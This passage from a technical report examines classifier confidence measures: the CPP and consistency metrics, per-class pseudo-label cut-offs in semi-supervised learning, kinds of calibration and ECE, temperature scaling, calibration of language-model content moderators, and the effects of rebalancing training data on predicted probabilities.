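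- The thresholds adapt to the model. If someone halved every predicted probability, both thresholds would halve as well, and CPP and CP would stay the same, while no location could then reach 0.9 for presence. CPP describes how the predictions spread out around the model's own averages, and S_k(t) describes how high they are.

Users can also set the thresholds themselves, and the result depends heavily on their choice. The package manual, *Confidence and Consistency of Predictive Distribution Models* (Bede-Fazekas and Somodi, 2024), includes an example with 1,000 simulated presences whose predictions are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. CP is 0 with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, because every prediction is uncertain, and 0.84 with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5.

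### Does a smaller drop mean better transfer?

The manual also defines consistency as the confidence on the evaluation data minus the confidence on the training data. It is usually negative, since confidence tends to be higher for locations used in training. Bede-Fazekas and Somodi treat it as a proxy for transferability, meaning how well a model will work in another region or period. The closer it is to zero, the better they expect the model to transfer.

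*Introduction to package 'confcons'* gives a worked example with 500 locations in Australia and four climate variables for each. Bede-Fazekas and Somodi divided the map into large blocks so that the training and evaluation data came from different areas. They compared a simple regression with a random forest of 10,000 trees that they had deliberately overfitted, so that it followed the training data too closely. The forest's CPP fell from 0.84 on the training data to 0.47 on the evaluation data, and the regression's fell from 0.68 to 0.49. They concluded that the regression is the better choice for extrapolation, for instance in a study of climate change.

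The published ratios make it possible to work out the counts behind them:

| Model and data | Observed presences | Certain (TP) | Uncertain (UP) | Missed (FN) | CPP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, training | 123 | 103 | 20 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Forest, evaluation | 120 | 44 | 50 | 26 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Regression, training | 123 | 83 | 39 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Regression, evaluation | 120 | 49 | 51 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

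On the evaluation data, the two models have nearly equal CPP and CP. The forest's drop is larger almost entirely because the forest was far more confident on the training data. The large drop is therefore good evidence that the forest overfitted, which is what the measure was intended to detect. It is weaker evidence about which model works better on other data, because that depends on how good the predictions still are after the drop.

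The evaluation blocks are a modest test of transfer, since neither model trained on them. The regression did slightly better there, with an AUROC (the chance that a random presence scores higher than a random absence) of 0.840, compared with 0.813 for the forest. It also missed 20 presences, while the forest missed 26. This evidence supports the recommendation, but the regression's advantage is much smaller than drops of 0.19 and 0.37 suggest. The forest's extra misses would be a better argument for the regression, but CPP leaves them out and CP counts them in the forest's favour. None of these numbers come from a new continent or a later climate, so the example cannot show which model would transfer better to either.

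A more basic problem with treating a small drop as a good sign is that a model returning random numbers would also produce one. Its mean prediction would be almost the same at presences as at absences, so the two thresholds would nearly meet and hardly any presence could fall between them. CPP and CP would therefore both be close to 1 on the training and evaluation data. Consistency would be close to zero, the best value it normally takes, even though the AUROC would be about 0.5. The software issues a warning if the lower threshold is not below the upper one, but with random numbers they would be in the right order about half the time. The introduction to the package presents confidence as a replacement for measures such as AUROC, but this example suggests it would be safer to use the two together.

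A second example in the same introduction shows how much the measures can disagree. It compares nine settings of MaxEnt, a popular method for modelling species, and also reports the Boyce index, which measures whether presences become more frequent as predicted suitability rises. The setting with the highest Boyce index, 0.95, had a CPP of 0.58. The two settings with the highest CPP, 0.76 and 0.73, had slightly positive consistency, and Bede-Fazekas and Somodi rejected both because a positive value may be an artefact. They chose a setting with a CPP of 0.70 and a consistency of −0.009. Its Boyce index of 0.87 was the lowest among the six settings that allowed curved relationships. Without data from another place or time, nobody can tell whether this setting or the one with the highest Boyce index gives the better model.

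### Counting confident predictions during training

Researchers in semi-supervised learning have used the numerator of S_k(t), the number of confident predictions in each class, to judge how well a model is learning each class. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model predicts a class for each unlabelled example, and if its confidence is above a cut-off, training treats the prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if it were the true label. FixMatch, a well-known method from 2020, applied the same cut-off, usually 0.95, to every class.

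With one high cut-off, a class that is hard to learn yields few pseudo-labels, so the model gets little further practice with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, responded by giving each class its own cut-off. Ideally they would have lowered the cut-off in line with the model's measured accuracy on the class. That would have required setting aside scarce labelled examples and testing the model again and again during training, so they used a count instead:

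σ(c) = number of unlabelled items labelled c with confidence above τ

β(c) = σ(c) / (largest σ of any class)

cut-off for class c = β(c) · τ

Here τ is the fixed cut-off, such as 0.95. The class with the most confident predictions keeps τ, and every other class gets a lower cut-off. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replaced β with β/(2 − β), which lowers the cut-offs of the weaker classes further. They also slowed the process early in training, when a model may put most items into one class more or less by accident.

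FlexMatch thus accepts more labels from a class when few predictions of that class are confident. A cautious user of a finished classifier would do the opposite, but some wrong labels are acceptable during training if the extra examples help the model learn. With only four labelled examples per class, FlexMatch had an error rate of 39.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, compared with 46.4% for FixMatch.

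The number of confident predictions in a class depends on both how well the model has learned the class and how large the class is, so the method assumes that the unlabelled data contain about equally many items of each class. In the 1,000-item example, with τ at 0.9, the common class has 810 confident predictions and the rare class has 25, so β for the rare class is 25/810, or 0.03, and its cut-off is also about 0.03. With two classes, the confidence of a predicted label is always at least 0.5, so every rare label would pass. They would all pass even if the model had learned the rare class perfectly and all 100 of its labels were above 0.9, because the cut-off would still be only 0.11.

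Zhang and colleagues found this problem on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which some digits are more common than others. With 1,000 labelled examples, the error rate was 2.0% for FixMatch and 6.7% for FlexMatch. They give as the probable cause that the smaller classes never reached a β close to 1, even when the model had learned them well, so their cut-offs stayed low and let wrong pseudo-labels through. The arithmetic above supports this explanation. On ImageNet, where class sizes range only from 732 to 1,300, FlexMatch still improved on FixMatch.

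S_k(t) removes the effect of class size by dividing by the number of items the model assigns to class k, but it can hide missed items. If a model labelled only five items "rare", all with high confidence, its share for that class would be 100% even if it had missed most of the class. The count of high-confidence predictions would be five, which is low enough to raise suspicion.

Later researchers changed both the cut-off and the signal behind it. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual weight. A pseudo-label gets full weight if its confidence is at or above the model's recent average μ, and below that its weight shrinks along a bell curve:

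weight = exp(−(confidence − μ)² / 2σ²)

In this formula, σ is the recent standard deviation of confidence. If μ is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, a pseudo-label at 0.75 gets a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.65 gets 0.14, so a small difference in confidence no longer decides whether an item is used. In a toy example by Chen and colleagues with only four labelled points, a fixed high cut-off excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the pseudo-labels that FlexMatch used were wrong. Chen and colleagues' method also gives more weight to classes that the model predicts less often. Wu, Pang and Huang (2025) also use weights in *Uncertainty-aware Long-tailed Weights Model the Utility of Pseudo-labels for Semi-supervised Learning*, and describe choosing a reasonable cut-off as an open problem.

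Weights do not help if the confidence is misleading. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) reports that methods with a cut-off accept markedly more wrong pseudo-labels when there is less labelled data, because the models become overconfident. *ULFine* (2025) reports a similar problem on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. A light form of fine-tuning produced far fewer wrong pseudo-labels than training only a final layer, but the wrong ones had higher confidence. More confident predictions in a class can therefore mean either that the model has learned the class better or that it has begun to overuse the label.

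In *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, Guo, Huang and Li (2026) object that FlexMatch counts high-confidence predictions in each class using the model's own output, so a high count may mean either that the model has learned the class or that it predicts the class too often. They study segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, using sonar, underwater and bad-weather images. They set the cut-off for each class by combining a measure of how hard the class is to learn with a measure of bias in the model's predictions. In one comparison, the new cut-offs raised recall on the rare classes from 62.5% to 86.4% and precision from 77.6% to 84.0%. Either measure alone raised recall only to about 77%.

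The result suggests that the fixed cut-off had been discarding many correct predictions in the rare classes. If most of those low-confidence predictions had been wrong, lower cut-offs should have added errors to the model's training labels and reduced its precision. *CoVar* (2026) notes the same problem in earlier work on segmentation. The result does not show that a user can accept every low-confidence label from a finished classifier, because the model here trained on the extra labels, which changed its predictions.

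## When confidence can be read as a probability of being right

A confidence of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated. Checking calibration takes many predictions with known true classes, because a single prediction is either right or wrong. The result also depends on how those predictions are grouped.

### Three kinds of calibration

Calibration of the top label, or overall calibration, concerns all predictions with the same confidence, whatever their class. It holds if, for every value c, a fraction c of the predictions with confidence c are right:

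P(label is right | confidence = c) = c

Class-wise calibration requires the same agreement within each predicted class. Of the letters labelled "complaint" with a confidence of 0.9, 90% must be complaints, and of those labelled "routine" with a confidence of 0.9, 90% must be routine:

P(true class is k | label is k, confidence = c) = c, for every class k

Calibration of the whole score vector also covers the scores of the classes that the model did not choose. If a network gives many letters scores of 0.7 for routine, 0.2 for complaint and 0.1 for invoice, then 70% of these letters must be routine, 20% complaints and 10% invoices:

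P(true class is k | scores = q₁, …, q_K) = q_k, for every class k

Calibration of the whole vector implies class-wise calibration, which implies overall calibration, but neither implication holds in reverse in general. With two classes, the label and its confidence determine both scores, so class-wise calibration and calibration of the whole vector are the same thing. With more classes, few items share nearly the same set of scores, so it is hard to check whether the whole vector is calibrated. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider this infeasible with as few as four or five classes.

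The names vary between papers. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) uses "top-label calibration" to mean overall calibration, but Gupta and Ramdas use the term for what this report calls class-wise calibration. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) uses "classwise" for a condition on every score that a class receives, including its scores for items with a different label. If the scores sum to 1, a class with a score above 0.5 must be the predicted class, so the two class-wise conditions can differ only at scores of 0.5 or less and are equivalent for a cut-off of 0.9.

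### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a picture. It divides the predictions into bins by confidence and plots the fraction right in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

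ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |fraction right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Suppose someone checks 1,000 predictions and finds the following:

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Right | Fraction right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. With a single bin for all 1,000 predictions, the mean confidence would be 0.87 and the fraction right 0.82, so the ECE would be 0.05. It would be lower because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors partly cancel when the bins are merged.

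Merging bins can never raise the ECE, so using too few can hide miscalibration. Using too many can make the ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9, and each prediction has its own bin. Nine predictions in ten are right, with a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy, and the tenth is wrong, with a gap of 0.9. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the true calibration error is zero.

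Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse the trade-off in choosing the number of bins for models with two classes. Their upper bound on the estimation error shrinks fastest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test items. The bound then shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes about eight times as many labelled items. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, finds a similar trade-off for models that predict a continuous quantity.

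ECE also depends on where the bins are placed. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) compares bins of equal width with bins that each hold the same number of predictions, using confidence values stated by language models. The two versions of ECE differed by up to 0.037 on identical predictions, because most of the stated values were the same few numbers. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two published ECE values may therefore come only from the choice of bins.

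Errors in the test labels can make a well-calibrated classifier look overconfident. Suppose the company's staff misjudge 5% of complaints and 5% of routine letters. Among letters with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.99, their verdicts will match the classifier's labels only 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1% of the time. Hanada and Futami point out that testing more letters does not remove this bias, and that a majority vote among several readers may not either. If the staff's error rates are known, the classifier's true accuracy on these letters can be recovered as (0.941 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.99. Their method can also estimate the error rates from how often several readers agree, provided that the readers make their mistakes independently.

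ECE also counts a gap of 0.05 the same wherever it occurs. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that such a gap is far more serious at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.95, it means that errors are twice as common as they should be (10% instead of 5%), while at 0.55 it means 50% instead of 45%. They propose the calibrated size ratio, in which every wrong prediction counts in inverse proportion to the chance of error that its confidence implied:

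CSR = (1/N) · Σ 1 / (1 − confidence), summed over the wrong predictions

An error at 0.9 counts as 10, and an error at 0.99 counts as 100. The ratio should be close to 1 for a calibrated classifier, and higher values indicate overconfidence. The objection to ECE is sound, but this ratio is very sensitive to single items. One error at 0.9999 among 1,000 predictions adds 10 to the ratio, even if the test label was wrong.

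### What a share implies about precision

Calibration makes it possible to calculate what a high-confidence share says about precision. If class-wise calibration holds, the precision of a label equals the mean confidence of the items that have it, apart from chance variation. The share doesn't give this mean, but it does limit it. With two classes, a fraction S of the label's predictions have a confidence between the cut-off t and 1, and the remaining 1 − S lie between 0.5 and t. Putting every prediction at the bottom of its range gives the lowest possible mean, and putting every prediction at the top gives the highest:

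tS + 0.5(1 − S) ≤ precision ≤ S + t(1 − S)

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, 25% of the rare labels and 90% of the common labels reached a confidence of 0.9. With perfect class-wise calibration, precision for the rare label is between 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.60 and 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.925. For the common label, it is between 0.86 and 0.99. These ranges overlap, so even then the shares of 25% and 90% are not enough to tell which label is more precise. For example, the rare label could be right 92% of the time and the common one 87%.

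More cut-offs narrow the ranges. The example also gave counts at 0.7 and 0.95, and the same reasoning can use all three:

| | From the share at 0.9 | From the shares at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare label | 0.60 to 0.925 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Common label | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |

The ranges no longer overlap, so the common label must have the higher precision. If class-wise calibration holds, the mean confidence for each label estimates its precision directly, so reporting that mean is even simpler.

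With K classes, the lowest possible confidence is 1/K instead of 0.5, so the lower limit on precision also falls. Only 0.3% of the Chandra classifier's pulsar labels had a score above 0.997. With eight classes, an astronomer can infer from this share only that precision is between about 13% and 99.7%.

The limits also provide a quick test of class-wise calibration when true labels are available. The company's classifier has the same shares as the example, 25% for "complaint" and 90% for "routine". If it were calibrated, at least 60% of its complaint labels would be right, but the staff found that only 50% were. With 120 such labels, chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall. At most 99% of its routine labels would be right, but 99.6% were. The classifier is overconfident about complaints and slightly underconfident about routine letters.

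### How overall calibration can hide a bad class

Opposite errors like these can cancel completely. Suppose another classifier labels 900 items "common" and 100 "rare", each with a confidence of 0.9. It gets 855 of the common labels and 45 of the rare labels right. In total, 900 of 1,000 predictions are right, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. But precision is 95% for the common label and 45% for the rare one. The high-confidence share at 0.9 is 100% for both.

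The problem becomes visible when the gap is calculated separately for each label, because it is 0.05 for the common label and 0.45 for the rare one. The weighted average of these gaps, called class-wise ECE, is 0.09. Like ECE, the calibrated size ratio hides the problem when it is calculated over all predictions together. The 100 errors count 10 each, so the ratio is exactly 1. Calculated by label, it is 0.5 for "common" and 5.5 for "rare".

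Gupta and Ramdas give a medical version of this example. A model predicts one disease for half the patients and another disease for the rest, always with a confidence of 0.6. It is right for 20% of the first half and all of the second, so its overall accuracy is 60% and its ECE is zero. They argue that a patient who hears "disease D, 60%" wants to know what fraction of people with the same prediction have D. Overall calibration instead gives the accuracy across everyone with a 60% prediction of any disease. A user always sees the label with the confidence, so there is no good reason to ignore the label when checking calibration.

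They found a milder form of the same effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Among predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the mean confidence of 0.545 nearly matched the overall accuracy. Yet in that range, the model was right only about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another. These two figures are rough because few predictions fell in that range, while almost 92% had a confidence of at least 0.9. The overall pattern is better supported, since class-wise ECE was often two to three times as high as ordinary ECE across four network designs.

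Measured expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be higher when a check uses smaller groups, because small groups produce noisier estimates. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of several decision models, reports an ECE of 0.020 for one system in one language. When the audit divided the test items by type of request, the median ECE was 0.039 and the worst was 0.077, but some groups may have had as few as 30 items. Any check of a rare class has the same problem, and rare classes are also more prone to real miscalibration because of how models learn from imbalanced data.

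### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues proposed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that minimizes the average of −ln(score of the true class) on labelled examples that the model did not train on. This leaves the model and its predicted labels unchanged.

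With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap g between the logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. If every item with a certain label has a gap of 3, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the share of those items with confidence above 0.9 from 100% to zero without changing any labels. At T = 2, an item needs a gap of 4.4 to reach 0.9, which would give 0.988 at T = 1. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore much stricter after scaling. High-confidence shares are not comparable between models whose scores are scaled differently, or between two versions of one model if someone recalibrated it in between.

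Changing the temperature without changing the cut-off can break a working system. *SECURE-AI* (2026) describes a cough detector that counted a sound as a cough if it scored at least 0.7. Applying the best temperature, 8.57, made recall collapse, because only sounds that had previously scored about 0.9993 or higher now reached 0.7. The detector worked again with a new cut-off of 0.54. High-confidence errors fell by 14.7 percentage points, but F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose by only 1.9 points. On the test recordings, precision was 59.9% and recall was 70.2%.

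A single temperature also cannot correct scores that are too high for some classes and too low for others. In the example with 95% and 45% precision, a higher temperature would bring the rare label's confidence closer to its precision but move the common label's further away. Kull and colleagues found this problem in another image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the model's scores were still too high for one class and too low for another. A statistical test at the 1% level did not reject overall calibration (p = 0.017), but it rejected calibration class by class (p < 0.0001). Their method, Dirichlet calibration, computes each new score from all the old ones and can treat classes differently, but it lowered the class-wise error only from 0.186 to 0.180. A simpler option is a separate temperature for each class, which can also help estimate accuracy without labels.

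### Calibration and ranking quality

Ranking quality is how well a classifier gives right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual values. It is measured by AUROC, which was used earlier to compare the confidence of language models. A classifier that gives every right prediction 0.7 and every wrong one 0.6 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but poor calibration. A user could find all its errors with a cut-off of 0.65, but a confidence of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, since every prediction with that confidence is wrong.

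Conversely, a model can be almost perfectly calibrated by always returning the base rates, as Kull and colleagues point out. For the company's post, such a model would give every letter 0.99 for routine and 0.01 for complaint. These scores satisfy all three kinds of calibration, and the high-confidence share for "routine" is 100%, but the classifier never finds a complaint and its AUROC is 0.5. A low ECE is therefore useful only together with a measure of how well the model tells items apart.

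Temperature scaling with two classes preserves the order of items by confidence, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. With three or more classes, the order can change. In the earlier table, the letter with logits 3, 2.9 and 0 has a slightly higher confidence than the letter with logits 3, 2.3 and 2.3 (0.51 against 0.50). At a temperature of 0.5, their confidences are 0.55 and 0.67, so their order reverses. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a similar example but says such reversals are likely to affect very few items.

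In experiments on medical images, calibration was also easier to repair than class separation. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), several rescaling methods reduced calibration error (ECE) by 54% to 77%, while AUROC, which in that paper measures how well the scores separate the classes, changed by about 0.001 on average. Calibration and class separation can deteriorate separately. On degraded images, two models still separated the classes well, but their ECE rose by about 0.1, which a hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed.

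*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead of ECE because language models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well. The measure should depend on the use. Good ranking is enough for choosing the 50 most doubtful letters to recheck, but estimating how many of the remaining labels are wrong requires calibration.

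Even good ranking and calibration don't guarantee that an individual prediction is correct. The systems in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* had AUROC values from 0.80 to 0.96, and one of them made 6 errors among 819 answers with a confidence of at least 0.97. If all those answers had a confidence of exactly 0.97, a calibrated system would make about 25 errors, so six is not evidence of overconfidence. However, the errors were among the answers that a user would be least likely to check.

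### Evidence from content moderation

Content moderation is a good test of these distinctions because a moderator has to decide whether to flag each item, and both kinds of error do harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing test sets into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, and gave them to six general-purpose language models. All six are fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Confidence was the probability a model assigned to the token for its chosen option. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

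| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 14% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 21% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 26% | 12% |
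| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46% | 33% |

All six models were overconfident, and scaling each model's scores with a single temperature reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. A confidence of 0.9 after scaling corresponded to an original score of about 0.997 for OLMo but more than 0.99999999 for Llama, so comparing the shares of items that the two models originally scored above 0.9 would have been meaningless.

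Llama and OLMo erred in opposite directions. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. With half the items harmful, Llama's flags were right about 52% of the time, hardly better than the base rate of 50%. OLMo's flags were right about 82% of the time, but its decisions not to flag were right only about 63% of the time. Even so, OLMo had one of the lowest ECE values before temperature scaling. If 5% of items were harmful instead of half, only about 20% of OLMo's flags would be right, and a temperature fitted to the balanced test might no longer be suitable.

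The direction of error also depended partly on the prompt. In a test of four models on three of the datasets, swapping the letters of the two options reversed the direction in 4 of 12 cases, all for Gemma or OLMo.

Hu also reports ECE separately for harmful and benign items. Llama's was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. Because this breakdown groups items by their true class, it mainly shows which kind of item a model gets wrong and does not measure class-wise calibration as defined above. Even the perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every letter a 0.99 probability of being routine has a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.99 on complaints, compared with 0.01 on routine letters.

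The confidence the models stated in their replies was better calibrated than token probability for all six models. For OLMo, the expected calibration error was 0.040 with stated confidence and 0.127 with token probability. But token probability was better for all six at ranking wrong answers below right ones. Keeping only the most confident half of the items cut Mistral's error rate by more than half, but OLMo's only from 32% to 25%. Fitting a temperature can't improve these error rates, because it doesn't change which items are in that half.

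How a model is trained also affects its confidence scores. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B for moderation in two ways. Training directly on correct labels gave an accuracy of 88.1% and an ECE of 0.039. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions after written reasoning, gave an accuracy of 88.8% and an ECE of 0.107. The reinforcement-trained models continued to give most predictions a confidence close to 1, so the two versions would have very different shares of high-confidence predictions despite similar accuracy.

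*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which 99.8% of a reasoning moderator's scores were zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the cut-off. With false alarms limited to 1%, the moderator kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, which temperature scaling with a single temperature reduced to 0.015.

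When a moderator acts without human review, its confident errors are the most dangerous. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measure these with the overconfident error rate, the fraction of all test items that a model gets wrong with a confidence above 90%. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. It had a low overconfident error rate and the lowest average ECE of the 13 models tested, at 0.088. Qwen3Guard was substantially worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.138 for its largest version, although it was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. But on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses, Qwen3Guard had the lower ECE. Hu's results suggest that fitting a temperature to each model might narrow LLaDA-Guard's overall advantage.

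The overconfident error rate depends on scaling as much as the high-confidence share does. A high enough temperature would reduce it to zero by moving every prediction below 90%, without correcting any errors. The rate can also hide errors in a small class, because it is a share of all items. On 10,000 letters, the company's classifier made 38 errors with at least 90% confidence, a rate of 0.38%. Six were routine letters labelled "complaint", which the staff would discover when they read the complaint pile. The other 32 were complaints labelled "routine", almost a third of all the complaints the company received.

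## How a rare class distorts confidence

The company's classifier gave high confidence to 90% of its routine labels but only 25% of its complaint labels. Complaints make up 1% of the post, and that rarity alone creates a gap between the two shares, even for a classifier that makes the best possible use of every letter. How people train and test a classifier on a rare class can also raise or lower its confidence.

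### What a low base rate does to a perfect classifier

Suppose a letter contains a phrase that is 20 times as common in complaints as in routine letters. This factor of 20 is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Bayes' rule combines it with the base rate, using odds (the probability of a complaint divided by the probability of a routine letter):

odds after reading the letter = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

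Suppose a letter's wording multiplies the odds that it is a complaint by 20. At a company where half of all letters are complaints, the odds rise from 1 to 20, a probability of 20/21, or 0.95. At a company where 1% are complaints, the odds rise from 1/99 to 20/99, a probability of 0.17. A classifier that calculates these probabilities correctly and picks the likelier label would therefore call the same letter "complaint" at the first company and "routine" at the second.

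| Base rate of complaints | Probability when the ratio is 20 | Ratio needed for the label "complaint" | Ratio needed for a confidence of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 999 | 8,991 |

At a base rate of 1%, the classifier labels a letter "complaint" with a confidence below 0.9 whenever the evidence favours a complaint by between 99 to 1 and 891 to 1. The probability that a letter is routine, however, is 0.99 before anyone opens it, and stays at 0.9 or more until the evidence favours a complaint by more than 11 to 1.

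To see how a class's rarity affects the high-confidence share, suppose the only evidence is a measurement x that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for routine letters and 3 for complaints. The likelihood ratio of complaint to routine letter is exp(3x − 4.5), and a classifier that uses this ratio in Bayes' rule is perfectly calibrated.

| | 50% complaints | 1% complaints |
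|---|---|---|
| High-confidence share of complaint labels, cut-off 0.9 | 79% | 38% |
| High-confidence share of routine labels, cut-off 0.9 | 79% | 99% |
| Precision of complaint labels | 93% | 80% |
| Recall of complaints | 93% | 49% |

Complaints are as easy to recognise in the right-hand column as in the left. The share is only 38% because complaint labels are less certain when complaints are rare, as the lower precision confirms. Raising the share without losing calibration would take better evidence, such as another measurement. A low share for a rare class can therefore be what a good classifier should produce.

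### Training on rebalanced data

Developers often respond to a rare class by changing the proportions in the training data. Undersampling discards common items at random, and oversampling repeats rare ones. SMOTE, introduced in 2002, creates artificial rare items. It picks a rare item xᵢ and one of its nearest rare neighbours xⱼ, and places a new point at a random position between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

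Class weighting doesn't change the data but makes errors on rare items count more during training, which affects the scores similarly.

A model trained on balanced data learns that half of all items belong to the rare class. If π is the real base rate, π′ the one in the training data and p′ the model's probability for the rare class, Bayes' rule gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = likelihood ratio × π′ / (1 − π′)

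Dividing out the training odds and multiplying by the real ones gives the corrected probability p:

p / (1 − p) = [p′ / (1 − p′)] × [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)]

If the training data is balanced but the real base rate is 1%, the correction divides the odds by 99. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become odds of 9/99, or a probability of about 0.08. A complaint label with a confidence of 0.9 would therefore be right about one time in twelve.

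If someone trained the bell-curve classifier on balanced data and used it on post with 1% complaints, it would label 7.5% of all letters "complaint", compared with 0.6% for the calibrated version. Recall would rise from 49% to 93%, but precision would fall from 80% to 12%. The classifier would have high confidence in 27% of its "complaint" labels, not far below the calibrated version's 38%, but only 38% of its high-confidence "complaint" labels would be right.

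With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each score by π_k / π′_k and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of routine letters, complaints and invoices gives a document scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the real proportions are 80%, 1% and 19%. The corrected scores are 0.75, 0.07 and 0.18. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the label, here from "complaint" to "routine".

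Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested the effect on patient data in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's logits to make its average prediction match the observed frequency. It was about 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, so the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk. Malignant tumours made up 19.2% of the training data, so the formula above predicts almost the same shift, ln(0.192 / 0.808) = −1.44.

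Rebalancing raised the share of malignant tumours that the models found at the usual threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to between 69% and 75%. It did not make the models better at telling the tumours apart, since AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. Lowering the threshold of the uncorrected models to 0.192 raised recall by about as much without changing their probabilities. With the rebalanced models, a doctor who treated every patient with a predicted risk above 30% would have done more harm than good by the study's measure, which weighs unnecessary treatments against cancers found.

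Logistic regression, the method in that study, is simple enough for the formula to fit well. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues tried more flexible methods, including random forests and boosted trees, in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They simulated 18 scenarios, with the rare class at 50%, 20% or 2% of the data, and built 30 kinds of model in each. The models without any correction for imbalance were always calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones.

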